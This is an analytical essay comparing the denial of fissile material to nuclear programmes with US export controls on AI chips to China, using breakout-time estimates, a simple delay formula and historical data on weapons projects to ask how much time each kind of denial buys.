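# Denying fissile material and denying AI chips: how much time each can buy

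## What is being denied, and why the two cases are compared

Denial, in arms control, means withholding a material, a device or a service from a state so that it reaches a capability later or not at all. Governments have used denial against nuclear weapons programmes since the 1940s, mainly by withholding fissile material (highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb) and the equipment for making it. Since October 2022 the United States has also used denial against Chinese artificial intelligence, through export rules that restrict sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the machinery for making them. It has tightened these rules at times and loosened them at others.

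Nuclear denial has some eighty years of history and chip denial has only four, so people who argue about chips often use the nuclear case as a precedent. How far it can guide thinking about chips depends on what suppliers withhold in each case and on what the target state, the one being denied, must do to manage without it.

### Fissile material

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so enrichment plants have to separate them using a difference in mass of about one per cent. Modern plants do this by spinning uranium in gas form inside centrifuges. Each centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so the gas has to pass through long chains of them. Most power reactors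 run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent, and bomb designers prefer about 90 per cent. The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel while a reactor burns it. A state must then dissolve the intensely radioactive spent fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing.

Either route to fissile material takes large, specialised plants that few states have. Making the material is the hard part of building a first bomb, and knowledge of how a bomb works is much easier to get. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a study of how governments could use control over computing hardware, cites historical cases in which a state had design information and still could not build the weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects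 civil nuclear sites, therefore tracks nuclear material by weight. Its "significant quantity", the amount from which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made, is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb, starting from what it already has, and it depends mostly on enrichment capacity.

Uranium ore is fairly common, so suppliers concentrate on the steps after mining. The governments of the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their export licences for reactors, centrifuge parts and the many industrial goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. Inspectors track nuclear material with seals, serial numbers, cameras and bookkeeping. Suppliers also reward restraint. The United States has or seeks nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, and Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*,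 describe the bargain as fuel for light-water reactors in return for a promise not to enrich uranium.

### AI chips

AI developers combine data, algorithms and compute, which is the amount of calculation available for training and running models. Data and algorithms can be sent as files, but compute comes from physical chips, which a supplier can refuse to ship.

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, thousands of chips work in parallel for weeks or months, passing data through the model and adjusting the weights a little each time so that its outputs improve. According to estimates used in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ operations to train, and its later GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Developers also need chips to run the trained model, which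 is called inference. Running one copy takes far less compute than training did, but a firm that serves millions of users or runs many copies at once needs a great deal in total. A chip shortage can therefore limit both how good a model a country's developers can train and how widely they can use it.

Few firms can make what these tasks require. The American company Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the fabrication of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary that opposes the nuclear comparison, names the same three firms, so the concentration is not in dispute. Other chipmaking tools come from a small group of firms listed in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, including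 Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

Memory is another chokepoint. Ordinary memory cannot deliver data fast enough to keep an AI processor working, so makers of AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for it. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* includes an industry analyst's estimate that this memory accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

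Half of these firms are not American. The United States applies its controls to them through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over certain goods made abroad if the manufacturer used American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip plant does. The first Trump administration used the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company.

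### The American controls, 2022 to 2026

The present controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that it would restrict China's ability to buy and manufacture certain high-end chips. The rules covered Nvidia's leading products, the A100 and the H100. Nvidia then made versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, that fell just under the limit. It cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

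An update on 17 October 2023 extended the controls to those versions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as an attempt to keep pace with the technology and close gaps that had become apparent over the year. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, which was strongest in memory speed and running models. Chinese chip designers could still buy high-bandwidth memory at this point. The bureau did not restrict sales of it to all of China until 2 December 2024, when it also restricted more of the equipment for making it.

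US policy on AI chip exports changed direction more than once in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant to stop China from getting advanced chips through third countries. The Trump administration abandoned it in May. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export its H20 chip to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) reported both notices in a securities filing, and Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) treated the requirement as a ban. On 14 July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted, according to AP News' *Nvidia to resume highly desired AI computer chip sales to China* (2025). Accounts differ on when approval came. Fortune (2025) dates the first licences to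 July, while the Congressional Research Service puts the approval in August, when the administration also asked for a share of the proceeds.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump made a larger concession, announcing that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. Until then officials had reviewed applications to export such chips with a presumption of denial, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would review them case by case, and it published the rule two days later.

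The latest change, by contrast, tightens the controls to cover remote access, meaning the use of chips in another country over a network without possessing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule on 15 November 2026 with *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), where "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to a law firm's note, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires licences for chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Any estimate of the effect of "the controls" has to account for this history, because China has faced at least five different regimes in four years, and for much of that time its firms could lawfully buy chips only somewhat worse than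 the best.

### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues give the fullest version of the analogy in an appendix that compares the two production chains. Miners extract uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and a plant enriches it to a low or high level. On the AI side, manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models. Training corresponds to enrichment because it produces a model below or above some level of capability. Both chains are long and costly, both can be monitored, and the product of each has both harmless and harmful uses.

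They correct the picture in a footnote. A chip is where the process happens, and data is the material that goes through it, so a chip resembles a centrifuge and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. This matters for denial because a shipment of enriched uranium is enough for only a fixed number of bombs, whereas a centrifuge keeps enriching for as long as it runs. A chip that reaches the target state likewise goes on training and running models until it wears out or falls too far behind newer chips to be worth the electricity it uses.

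Chips look easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect, because some steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use items on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59. On this basis Belfield, also a lead author of the 2024 study, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with certified AI regulation could import the best chips. The figures are good evidence that suppliers can start a denial policy without gathering dozens of governments, but weaker evidence about how long it would last, since they don't show how quickly a determined state could add a manufacturer of its own.

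In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that uranium became the linchpin of atomic power and that AI chips are now similarly important. They want governments to track high-end chips and stop smuggling, much as governments restrict fissile material. The targets they name for this kind of denial are "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, although people often cite their strategy in debates about China. Between the great powers, they rely on deterrence through mutual threats to sabotage any AI project that seems about to give one side dominance. Their version of the analogy therefore gives little direct support to the idea that withholding chips can hold back a country with China's industry.

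Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, has likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the comparison "stupid" in a talk at Stanford, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. Huang said that a billion people have Nvidia processors and that he recommends them to his family, which he would not do with atomic bombs. Both men have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would gain from better chips, and Nvidia would like to sell them those chips. Neither remark fits the controlled chips very well. Amodei's comparison skips several steps, because a chip is a means of production, closer to a centrifuge than to a warhead. Huang's billion users mostly own processors for games and graphics, while the controls are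 aimed at data-centre chips used by the thousand.

### What the critics object to

Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero argue in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the differences between the two technologies outweigh the similarities. They say that nuclear programmes have a recognisable line between civil and military use, because a country can generate electricity without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, but that AI has no such line. A system that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent, and no inspector could tell which use it was for by looking at the machine.

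Klyman and Piliero are right that civil and military uses are easier to separate for nuclear technology than for chips, but they overstate how separate the nuclear uses are. France reprocesses spent fuel for civil use, and the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Still, a nuclear supplier can refuse to sell a country enrichment technology while selling it reactors and fuel. A chip supplier has no comparable substitute to offer, so a refusal meant to hinder the Chinese military also harms hospitals, banks and phone makers. This gives the Chinese state and Chinese firms a commercial reason, as well as a military one, to find a way around the denial.

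The other main objection concerns excludability, the degree to which a supplier can keep others from using something. The AI Frontiers contributors argue that AI has no input comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium. They concede that compute comes closest, but smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms can get more out of existing chips. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control compute, but they see a problem with controlling finished models. Anyone can copy weights that a developer has published, and many models only a generation behind the best are free to download.

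Sastry and colleagues also concede that they find no obvious nuclear parallel to published model weights, which let a person with moderate skill skip the expensive training. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium. They add that chips emit no radiation, so customs officers cannot find them with the detectors that pick up nuclear material.

These objections weigh heavily against the hope that chip controls could keep advanced AI out of a large country permanently, but few careful proponents hope for that. Sastry and colleagues suggest that control of compute may influence "not whether but *when*" a capability becomes available, because progress in hardware and software keeps lowering the price of reaching any given level of capability. AI Frontiers, from the opposing side, makes nearly the same point, that export controls give the controlling country "a window of time" before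 competitors catch up. The two sides disagree mostly about how long the window is and whether it is worth the trouble.

### How long, and until what

The relevant measure is delay, which is the date on which a target state reaches a capability under denial minus the date on which it would have reached the same capability without denial. Nobody can observe the date without denial, and much of the disagreement about chip controls is about that date. Delay can differ considerably from the capability gap, which is the number of months a rival's models take to match the measured performance of the leading models. If Chinese models trail American ones by eight months, and would have trailed by five with free access to chips, the controls account for three months of the gap.

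A delay also needs an end point, which is much clearer in the nuclear case. One significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is a definite threshold, and a state that passes it has changed its position in the world even if its bomb is crude. According to an article in AI Frontiers, AI has no such threshold, unless a future breakthrough gives its owner a lasting lead. AI's value rises with its performance, which keeps improving. A Chinese developer that matches last year's best American model has reached a real milestone, but by then American developers have better models.

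An estimate of the delay from chip denial means little unless it specifies which capability is delayed. One possibility is training a first model at a stated level of performance, which a developer could do by putting most of its chips into a single training run. Another is running such a model for a whole economy or an army, which takes many more chips and could come considerably later.

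## How a shortage turns into a delay

When a supplier withholds equipment, the target state has less of it than it otherwise would. The length of the resulting delay depends on how much equipment the state needs in total and how fast its supply grows. A short formula can calculate the delay from these two quantities, and the formula for a first bomb gives much longer delays than the one for an AI model.

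### The time to a first bomb

A first bomb takes a fixed quantity of fissile material. If Q is that quantity, r is what the state's plant produces in a year, and B is the number of years it takes to build the plant, the material is ready after roughly

T = B + Q / r

Suppose a state's plant would have made one bomb's worth of material a year. If suppliers withhold enough centrifuges to cut output to one ninth of that, making the same amount takes nine years instead of one, a delay of eight years. Any extra time the state needs to build the plant without foreign parts adds to this delay.

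Engineers usually express Q in separative work units, which measure the work needed to separate the two uranium isotopes. In *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, published by the Washington Institute shortly before the 2015 nuclear deal, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency, estimates that making one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units. Each of Iran's first-generation centrifuges could do up to one unit of work a year, so the 9,000 then running would have needed six to seven months. All 18,000 installed machines would have needed about three months, and 6,500 would have needed about nine. The time also rises in proportion to the number of bombs. In *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, Lincy and Milhollin (2025) calculate that 3,000 centrifuges of a later model would take at least four months to make material for one bomb and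 twenty months for five.

A state that already holds partly enriched uranium has done some of the work, and only the remainder counts towards Q. Most of the work comes at low enrichment levels. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. An ideal plant has to remove about 965 of the others to reach 20 per cent, but only about 27 more to reach 90 per cent. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) puts uranium at 20 per cent about nine tenths of the way to bomb grade, measured by effort.

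After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran Watch, a website that tracks the country's weapons programmes, estimated how long a secret plant would need to make material for five bombs. The estimates are minimum times and exclude B, the time to build the plant and install the machines.

| Starting material | Work remaining (units) | Plant with 1,566 centrifuges | Plant with 3,132 centrifuges |
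|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | about 19,500 | 992 days | 496 days |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | about 6,000 | 305 days | 153 days |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | about 560 | 29 days | 15 days |

In every row, doubling the number of centrifuges halves the time needed, while starting from uranium enriched to 60 per cent instead of natural uranium cuts it by a factor of more than thirty. Withholding centrifuges can therefore achieve little once the target state has built up a stock of 60 per cent uranium.

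The 2015 deal limited Iran to 5,060 first-generation centrifuges and 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 per cent. The Arms Control Association reports that breakout time rose from two or three months to about twelve. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then expanded its enrichment. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put breakout time at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Most of the fall in breakout time came from Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Goldston calculates in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* that, in enriching uranium to 60 per cent, Iran had already done 99 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

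Breakout time covers only the time needed to produce the material. According to the Congressional Research Service, when negotiators concluded the deal, US intelligence agencies thought Iran would need about a year to make the rest of the weapon and could do that while producing the material. A state that does both at once gets its bomb when the slower job is finished. If the material takes a week and the rest of the weapon takes a year, a somewhat larger or smaller centrifuge plant doesn't change the date. Denying material delays a bomb only while material is the bottleneck, which it usually is for a state starting from nothing.

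### The time to a given AI capability

For AI, the quantity to watch is effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, efficiency doubles.

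Compute and algorithmic efficiency usually grow by yearly factors, gC and gA, rather than by fixed amounts. If a country's compute doubles and its methods become three times as efficient each year, it has six times as much effective compute after one year and thirty-six times as much after two.

Now suppose that denial leaves a state with 1/k of the compute it would have had, and that nothing else changes. The state reaches any given capability late, at the point where growth has made up the missing factor of k. The delay D, in years, is

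D = ln k / (ln gC + ln gA)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take k = 9, gC = 2 and gA = 3, which are illustrative inputs and not estimates for China. After a year of waiting, the state has made up a factor of six and is still short by a factor of 1.5, which takes it nearly three months more. The delay is about 15 months. With a threefold shortage it is about 7 months. If methods did not improve at all (gA = 1), the state would have to make up the ninefold shortage with new chips alone, and the delay would be about 38 months.

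The length of the delay is sensitive to gA, which nobody knows well. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates from 3 to 60. At 60, the ninefold shortage would cause a delay of less than six months.

The formula works without any theory of how capability rises with effective compute, because the denied state follows the same curve, only later. It does require that capability dep 
end on effective compute and little else. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the same premise and report a partial check. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time. They compared small and large models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the developers had used much the same methods at every size. Time horizon rose with training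 compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, with a similar slope in both families, over about four orders of magnitude. The line levelled off somewhat at the top, and because they tested only two families, they do not call the result decisive.

### Why the two delays differ so much

The table below applies the same shortages to both cases. The nuclear column is for a plant that would have taken one year to make the material, with no change in building time. The AI columns use compute that doubles every year.

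| The state has this share of what it would have had | Delay to a first bomb's material | Delay to an AI capability, gA = 3 | Delay to an AI capability, gA = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 years | 7 months | 19 months |
| 1/9 | 8 years | 15 months | 38 months |
| 1/81 | 80 years | 29 months | 76 months |

An enrichment plant of constant size adds the same amount of material every year, so a state with one ninth of the output needs nine times as many years to produce the same amount. Effective compute grows by the same factor every year, so a year of waiting always offsets the same factor of shortage. A threefold shortage causes a delay of 7 months, and a ninefold shortage causes a delay of 14 months. Doubling the delay again, to 28 months, would take an 81-fold shortage.

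The difference comes from growth and has little to do with uranium or silicon themselves. A single training run follows the nuclear formula as long as chips and methods stay the same. A run that takes three months on a full set of chips takes 27 months on one ninth of them. If the developer instead waits 15 months for more chips and better methods and then trains for three, it finishes after 18 months.

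The nuclear case changes just as much once output can grow. An enrichment programme that starts at one ninth of a bomb's worth of material a year and doubles its output every year would have enough for a bomb in a little under three years instead of nine. Heinonen warned in 2015 that some of the centrifuges Iran was developing might be ten to twenty times as efficient as its first model, although he expected Iran to need at least three years to run them on a semi-industrial scale. Nuclear suppliers therefore try to withhold the parts and materials for building centrifuges as well as the centrifuges themselves. The American controls on chipmaking machinery follow the same logic. They lower gC, whereas refusing to sell chips raises k.

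### Whether a compute shortage also slows the research

The formula assumes the target state gets gA regardless of how many chips it has. That is reasonable if its developers can learn new methods from papers or from models that others have published, but much less so if they have to find the methods themselves, because that requires experiments, which use compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI developers spend most of their compute on experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that hardware controls could slow AI meaningfully if new methods require matching amounts of compute, but could have less effect than hoped if they do not.

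Whitfill and colleagues model the first possibility with equations in which the speed of progress in methods depends on the compute available for experiments. Over time, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the growth of that compute. A state under denial still improves its methods, but from a lower level, because it has run fewer experiments. In the long run, effective compute depends on compute alone, so the state reaches a given capability only when its stock of compute has grown by a factor of k. For the ninefold shortage, with compute doubling yearly, that takes 38 months. The delay is the same as with gA = 1, even though the state's methods keep improving.

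Separate research points to the same limit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with older and newer methods and measured how much compute each method saved. Most of the newer methods saved a similar, modest share at every model size tested. The big exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose savings grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach an easy target and about 29 times less to reach a harder one. A developer with few chips can adopt such a method immediately and still gain less from it than a developer with many. But the models in the study had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the claim that such methods account for most of the progress up to 2023 rests on extrapolating well beyond that size.

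The best evidence on the other side comes from Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which lists 36 innovations that went into training Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, along with how much hardware their inventors used. About half would have been possible with eight Nvidia H100 chips or fewer. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably already have enough hardware for it. The count leaves out failed experiments, unpublished methods from the leading companies, and often the large runs that later showed an idea still worked at scale. The hardware behind a typical innovation was roughly doubling every year, and on that trend the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

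These findings can be reconciled because Barnett's is about what it takes to invent a method, while Gundlach and colleagues' is about what a developer gains from using it. A Chinese laboratory could be as inventive as any other and still gain less from its inventions because it trains smaller models. It is also unsettled how far researchers can substitute for compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two estimates based on limited data. In one, research labour and compute are strong substitutes. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments that matter, extra labour is almost useless without extra compute.

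With the illustrative inputs, a ninefold shortage delays a state by 15 to 38 months. The delay would be at the lower end if the state could import all its methods and they worked equally well at every scale, and at the upper end if its progress in methods depended entirely on its own compute.

### When growth is not steady

The formula also assumes that denial shrinks the state's compute by a constant factor. In practice, denial may slow the growth of compute, which delays more distant capabilities by longer. If compute grows by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 2, with gA still at 3, a capability that was three years away arrives about 7 months late, and one that was six years away arrives about 14 months late. Whitfill and colleagues also find that harder milestones slip further when they apply their model to OpenAI's own spending plans, under which compute growth slows after about 2028.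 This pattern matters more than their specific dates. In their projection, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can complete them four times out of five arrives seven years later than the old trend implied.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) expected developers with restricted hardware to trail the frontier by two to three years. It estimated that training compute doubled every seven months and algorithmic efficiency every eight to nine. At those rates, the formula gives a lag of only about one year for a ninefold shortage. A lag of two or three years would require either a far larger shortage or developers whose compute had almost stopped growing.

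Growth could also speed up, because AI systems increasingly help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues work out what it would take for progress to accelerate even without more staff or chips. On their calibration, each one-point rise in an index of model capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, and they see signs that it is rising.

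Faster growth shortens the delay from a given shortage. If effective compute grew thirty-six-fold a year instead of sixfold, the ninefold shortage would delay the target state by 7 months rather than 15. The state would still be just as far behind, because 7 months would then bring as much progress as 15 months at the slower rate. Some companies may also speed up more than others. Epoch AI points out that companies with more compute can run more copies of their best models as researchers, which could widen their lead in capability even if the compute gap stayed the same.

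### Delay, capability gap and scale

So far D has been the delay in reaching a fixed capability. If the leader's effective compute grows at the same rate as the target state's, the same formula also gives the capability gap between them, but k must then be the whole compute gap, or the leader's compute divided by the target state's. Suppose a country would have had one third of the leader's compute without denial, and denial cuts its compute to one ninth of that amount, or 1/27 of the leader's. The compute gap is then 27, and at sixfold annual growth the country's models trail the leader's by about 22 months. Denial accounts for about 15 of those months, and the country would have trailed by the other 7 anyway.

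The delay depends on the compute gap between the largest projects on each side, which can be much smaller than the gap between countries. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which defends a forecast of AI development up to 2028, estimated that the United States had about five times as much advanced compute as China in 2024. Its forecasters nevertheless expected China to trail by only three to six months, assuming that China would gather most of its chips into one national project with 10 per cent of the world's compute, while the leading American project would have 15 to 20 per cent. At sixfold annual growth, a 1.5- to 2-fold gap between projects gives a delay of three to five months, so their forecast is consistent with the formula if China does concentrate its chips in this way.

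We also cannot tell from the gap in months alone how long a follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. When the leader halts, this follower needs twelve months to catch up, because the closer it comes, the less there is left to copy. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months. Gan's inputs are illustrative, but the comparison shows that two countries equally far behind can differ greatly in how much they depend on the leader.

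The number of copies of a model that a country can run falls in direct proportion to its chip supply, not logarithmically. Each copy needs a certain amount of compute, so a country with one ninth of the chips can run one ninth of the copies. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the research institute RAND, argues that focusing on whether Chinese models match American ones misses the advantage of running more copies, because ten times the compute amounts to ten times as many AI workers. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect a nation's power to depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them.

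A government can shorten the delay in training its best model by taking compute from other uses. Suppose that a country normally puts 20 per cent of its compute into its largest training run, and that chip denial cuts its total compute to one ninth. Raising the training run's share to 60 per cent reduces the shortage for training from ninefold to threefold and the delay from 15 months to 7. Everything else, including serving users, then gets one eighteenth of the compute it would have had. The country would appear to have lost little, since outsiders mostly see how good its best model is.

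### A threshold and a sliding scale

The nuclear threshold may be higher than one bomb. The Arms Control Association argues that a single untested weapon is a poor deterrent and that Iran would be unlikely to accept the consequences of breaking out to get just one. Iran's weapons programme before 2004 aimed at five warheads. Goldston similarly argues that one successful test would carry great weight because Iran might have material for eight more bombs. If the real threshold is five bombs, Q is five times as large and the delay from a given cut in output is five times as long. The threshold is still a fixed number that does not rise when other states build more bombs.

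AI has no such fixed number, because better methods help the leader as well as those behind. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates these two effects. More developers can reach any given capability (the access effect), while the developers with the most compute also reach capabilities that nobody had before (the performance effect).

The right measure depends on what the government imposing denial fears. If it fears a model that could guide someone through making a nerve agent, the right measure is the delay to a fixed capability, because such a model would be dangerous however good the best models elsewhere had become. In a contest between hackers and defenders who both use AI, the capability gap matters more. For economic output, or the number of drones an army can control at once, the scale of deployment may matter more than either measure.

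## How long denial delayed nuclear programmes

The formula for a first bomb gives delays of many years, but only because it holds everything constant except the supply of equipment. Real programmes also differ in money, talent and leadership, and nobody can rerun one without denial. Researchers therefore compare programmes from different periods and countries, and disagree about how much denial contributed to the differences in how long they took.

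### Seventeen weapons projects

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, lists 17 states that launched a dedicated effort to get the bomb. He leaves out states that only explored the idea, such as Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan. Each effort runs from when leaders decide to pursue a bomb until the first successful test, until untested weapons become operational (in a few cases), or until the state gives up.

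All seven of the projects that began between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, three succeeded, taking about 17 years on average.

| Project | Start | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | gave up | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | gave up | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | succeeded | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | succeeded | 5 |
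| Yugoslavia | 1974 | gave up | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | gave up | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | succeeded | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | gave up | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | undecided when Hymans wrote | 26 |
| Syria | 2001 | gave up | 6 |

Iran still had no bomb when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in 2025, forty years after the start date in the table.

Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in the success rate. If the ten successes had been distributed randomly among the 17 projects, the probability that all seven early projects succeeded would have been less than 1%. The individual entries are less certain. Hymans calls the data "hardly unimpeachable" because states hide these projects and scholars disagree about which ones to count. He took most of his entries from an existing dataset, but removed Argentina, which he believes never had a weapons project, and added Yugoslavia and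 Syria. He reports that other scholars' lists show the same trends.

The ten-year difference between the two averages comes from comparing different groups of states, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed around 1970. To isolate the delay that denial caused, one would have to know how long the same state would have taken with and without denial.

### Bad management or withheld supplies

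Hymans blames bad management for the slowdown. A bomb project needs large numbers of scientists and engineers to do meticulous work for years, and he argues that they do it well only when political leaders leave technical decisions to them. In a state with strong institutions, a leader who interferes in technical work faces consequences. Under personal rule, officials expect interference, and the more the ruler wants the bomb, the more he meddles. Most early projects were in states with strong institutions, while most later ones were in developing countries with personal rule.

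China looks like a counterexample. It was poor, isolated and under Mao's personal rule, yet it tested a bomb nine years after starting, three years ahead of its own target. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and put expertise ahead of political loyalty. He argues that with a merely competent manager, China would have had no bomb when the Cultural Revolution began and probably none when it ended. He may be right, but a theory that can attribute an exception to one man's brilliance is hard to refute. Whatever the reason, China, the target of American chip controls, was one of the faster countries to build a bomb.

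The rival explanation is that suppliers stopped selling. India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, and the main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France decided in 1976 to stop exporting reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in 1977. The US Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) argues more generally that more countries get what they need for a weapons programme when suppliers compete than when they form a cartel.

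Hymans gives this explanation little weight. He says inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, when the slowdown was already well under way. Western intelligence services did not know the scale of Iraq's badly managed project until after the 1991 Gulf War. Goods from abroad did not guarantee success. Libya bought a complete kit for a centrifuge plant from the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, but inspectors who came to remove it found much of it still in its packing crates. Money doesn't explain the pattern either, since the states that failed had higher average incomes per head than those that succeeded.

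The Libyan case is strong evidence that equipment alone is not enough, but Hymans's argument about timing is weaker than it looks. Export controls on centrifuge parts may have been feeble in the 1970s, but controls on reprocessing plants were not. South Korea gave up the purchase of a French plant in 1975, and Pakistan lost its French plant in 1978. The 1970 cut-off does not help separate the two explanations, because even the projects that began before India's test ran mostly under the restrictions that followed it.

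The two explanations are also compatible. When a supplier refuses a part, a well-run project loses some months designing a substitute, but a badly run project may never produce one. The same refusal could therefore delay one state's programme by a year and end another's.

### How hard a centrifuge is to build

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear scientist who once advised the State Department, reviews the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concludes that nearly all states could now build a basic enrichment centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled goods. Summaries of his count differ slightly. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that 13 of the 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help, while Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 acquired centrifuges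 with a minimum of people and equipment.

According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), programmes working without foreign assistance took 25 months on average, give or take 11, to develop a basic centrifuge ready for mass production. The American and British programmes of 1960 each took about 15 months. Each had no more than 15 technical staff, who had modest educations, no relevant experience and tools like those in a college workshop today. Australia's, the slowest independent programme, took almost six years with three to six people.

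Making the machines in quantity is a bigger job but an easier one. About 5,000 basic centrifuges can produce enough uranium for roughly one simple implosion bomb a year. An assembly line making 20 a day would produce that many in a year, and Kemp estimates it would need 15 to 30 workers. The British hired unskilled labour, including milkmen, for their pilot plant. Kemp estimates the centrifuges would cost under $10 million in 2012 prices, although the building, pipes and control systems might cost more than that.

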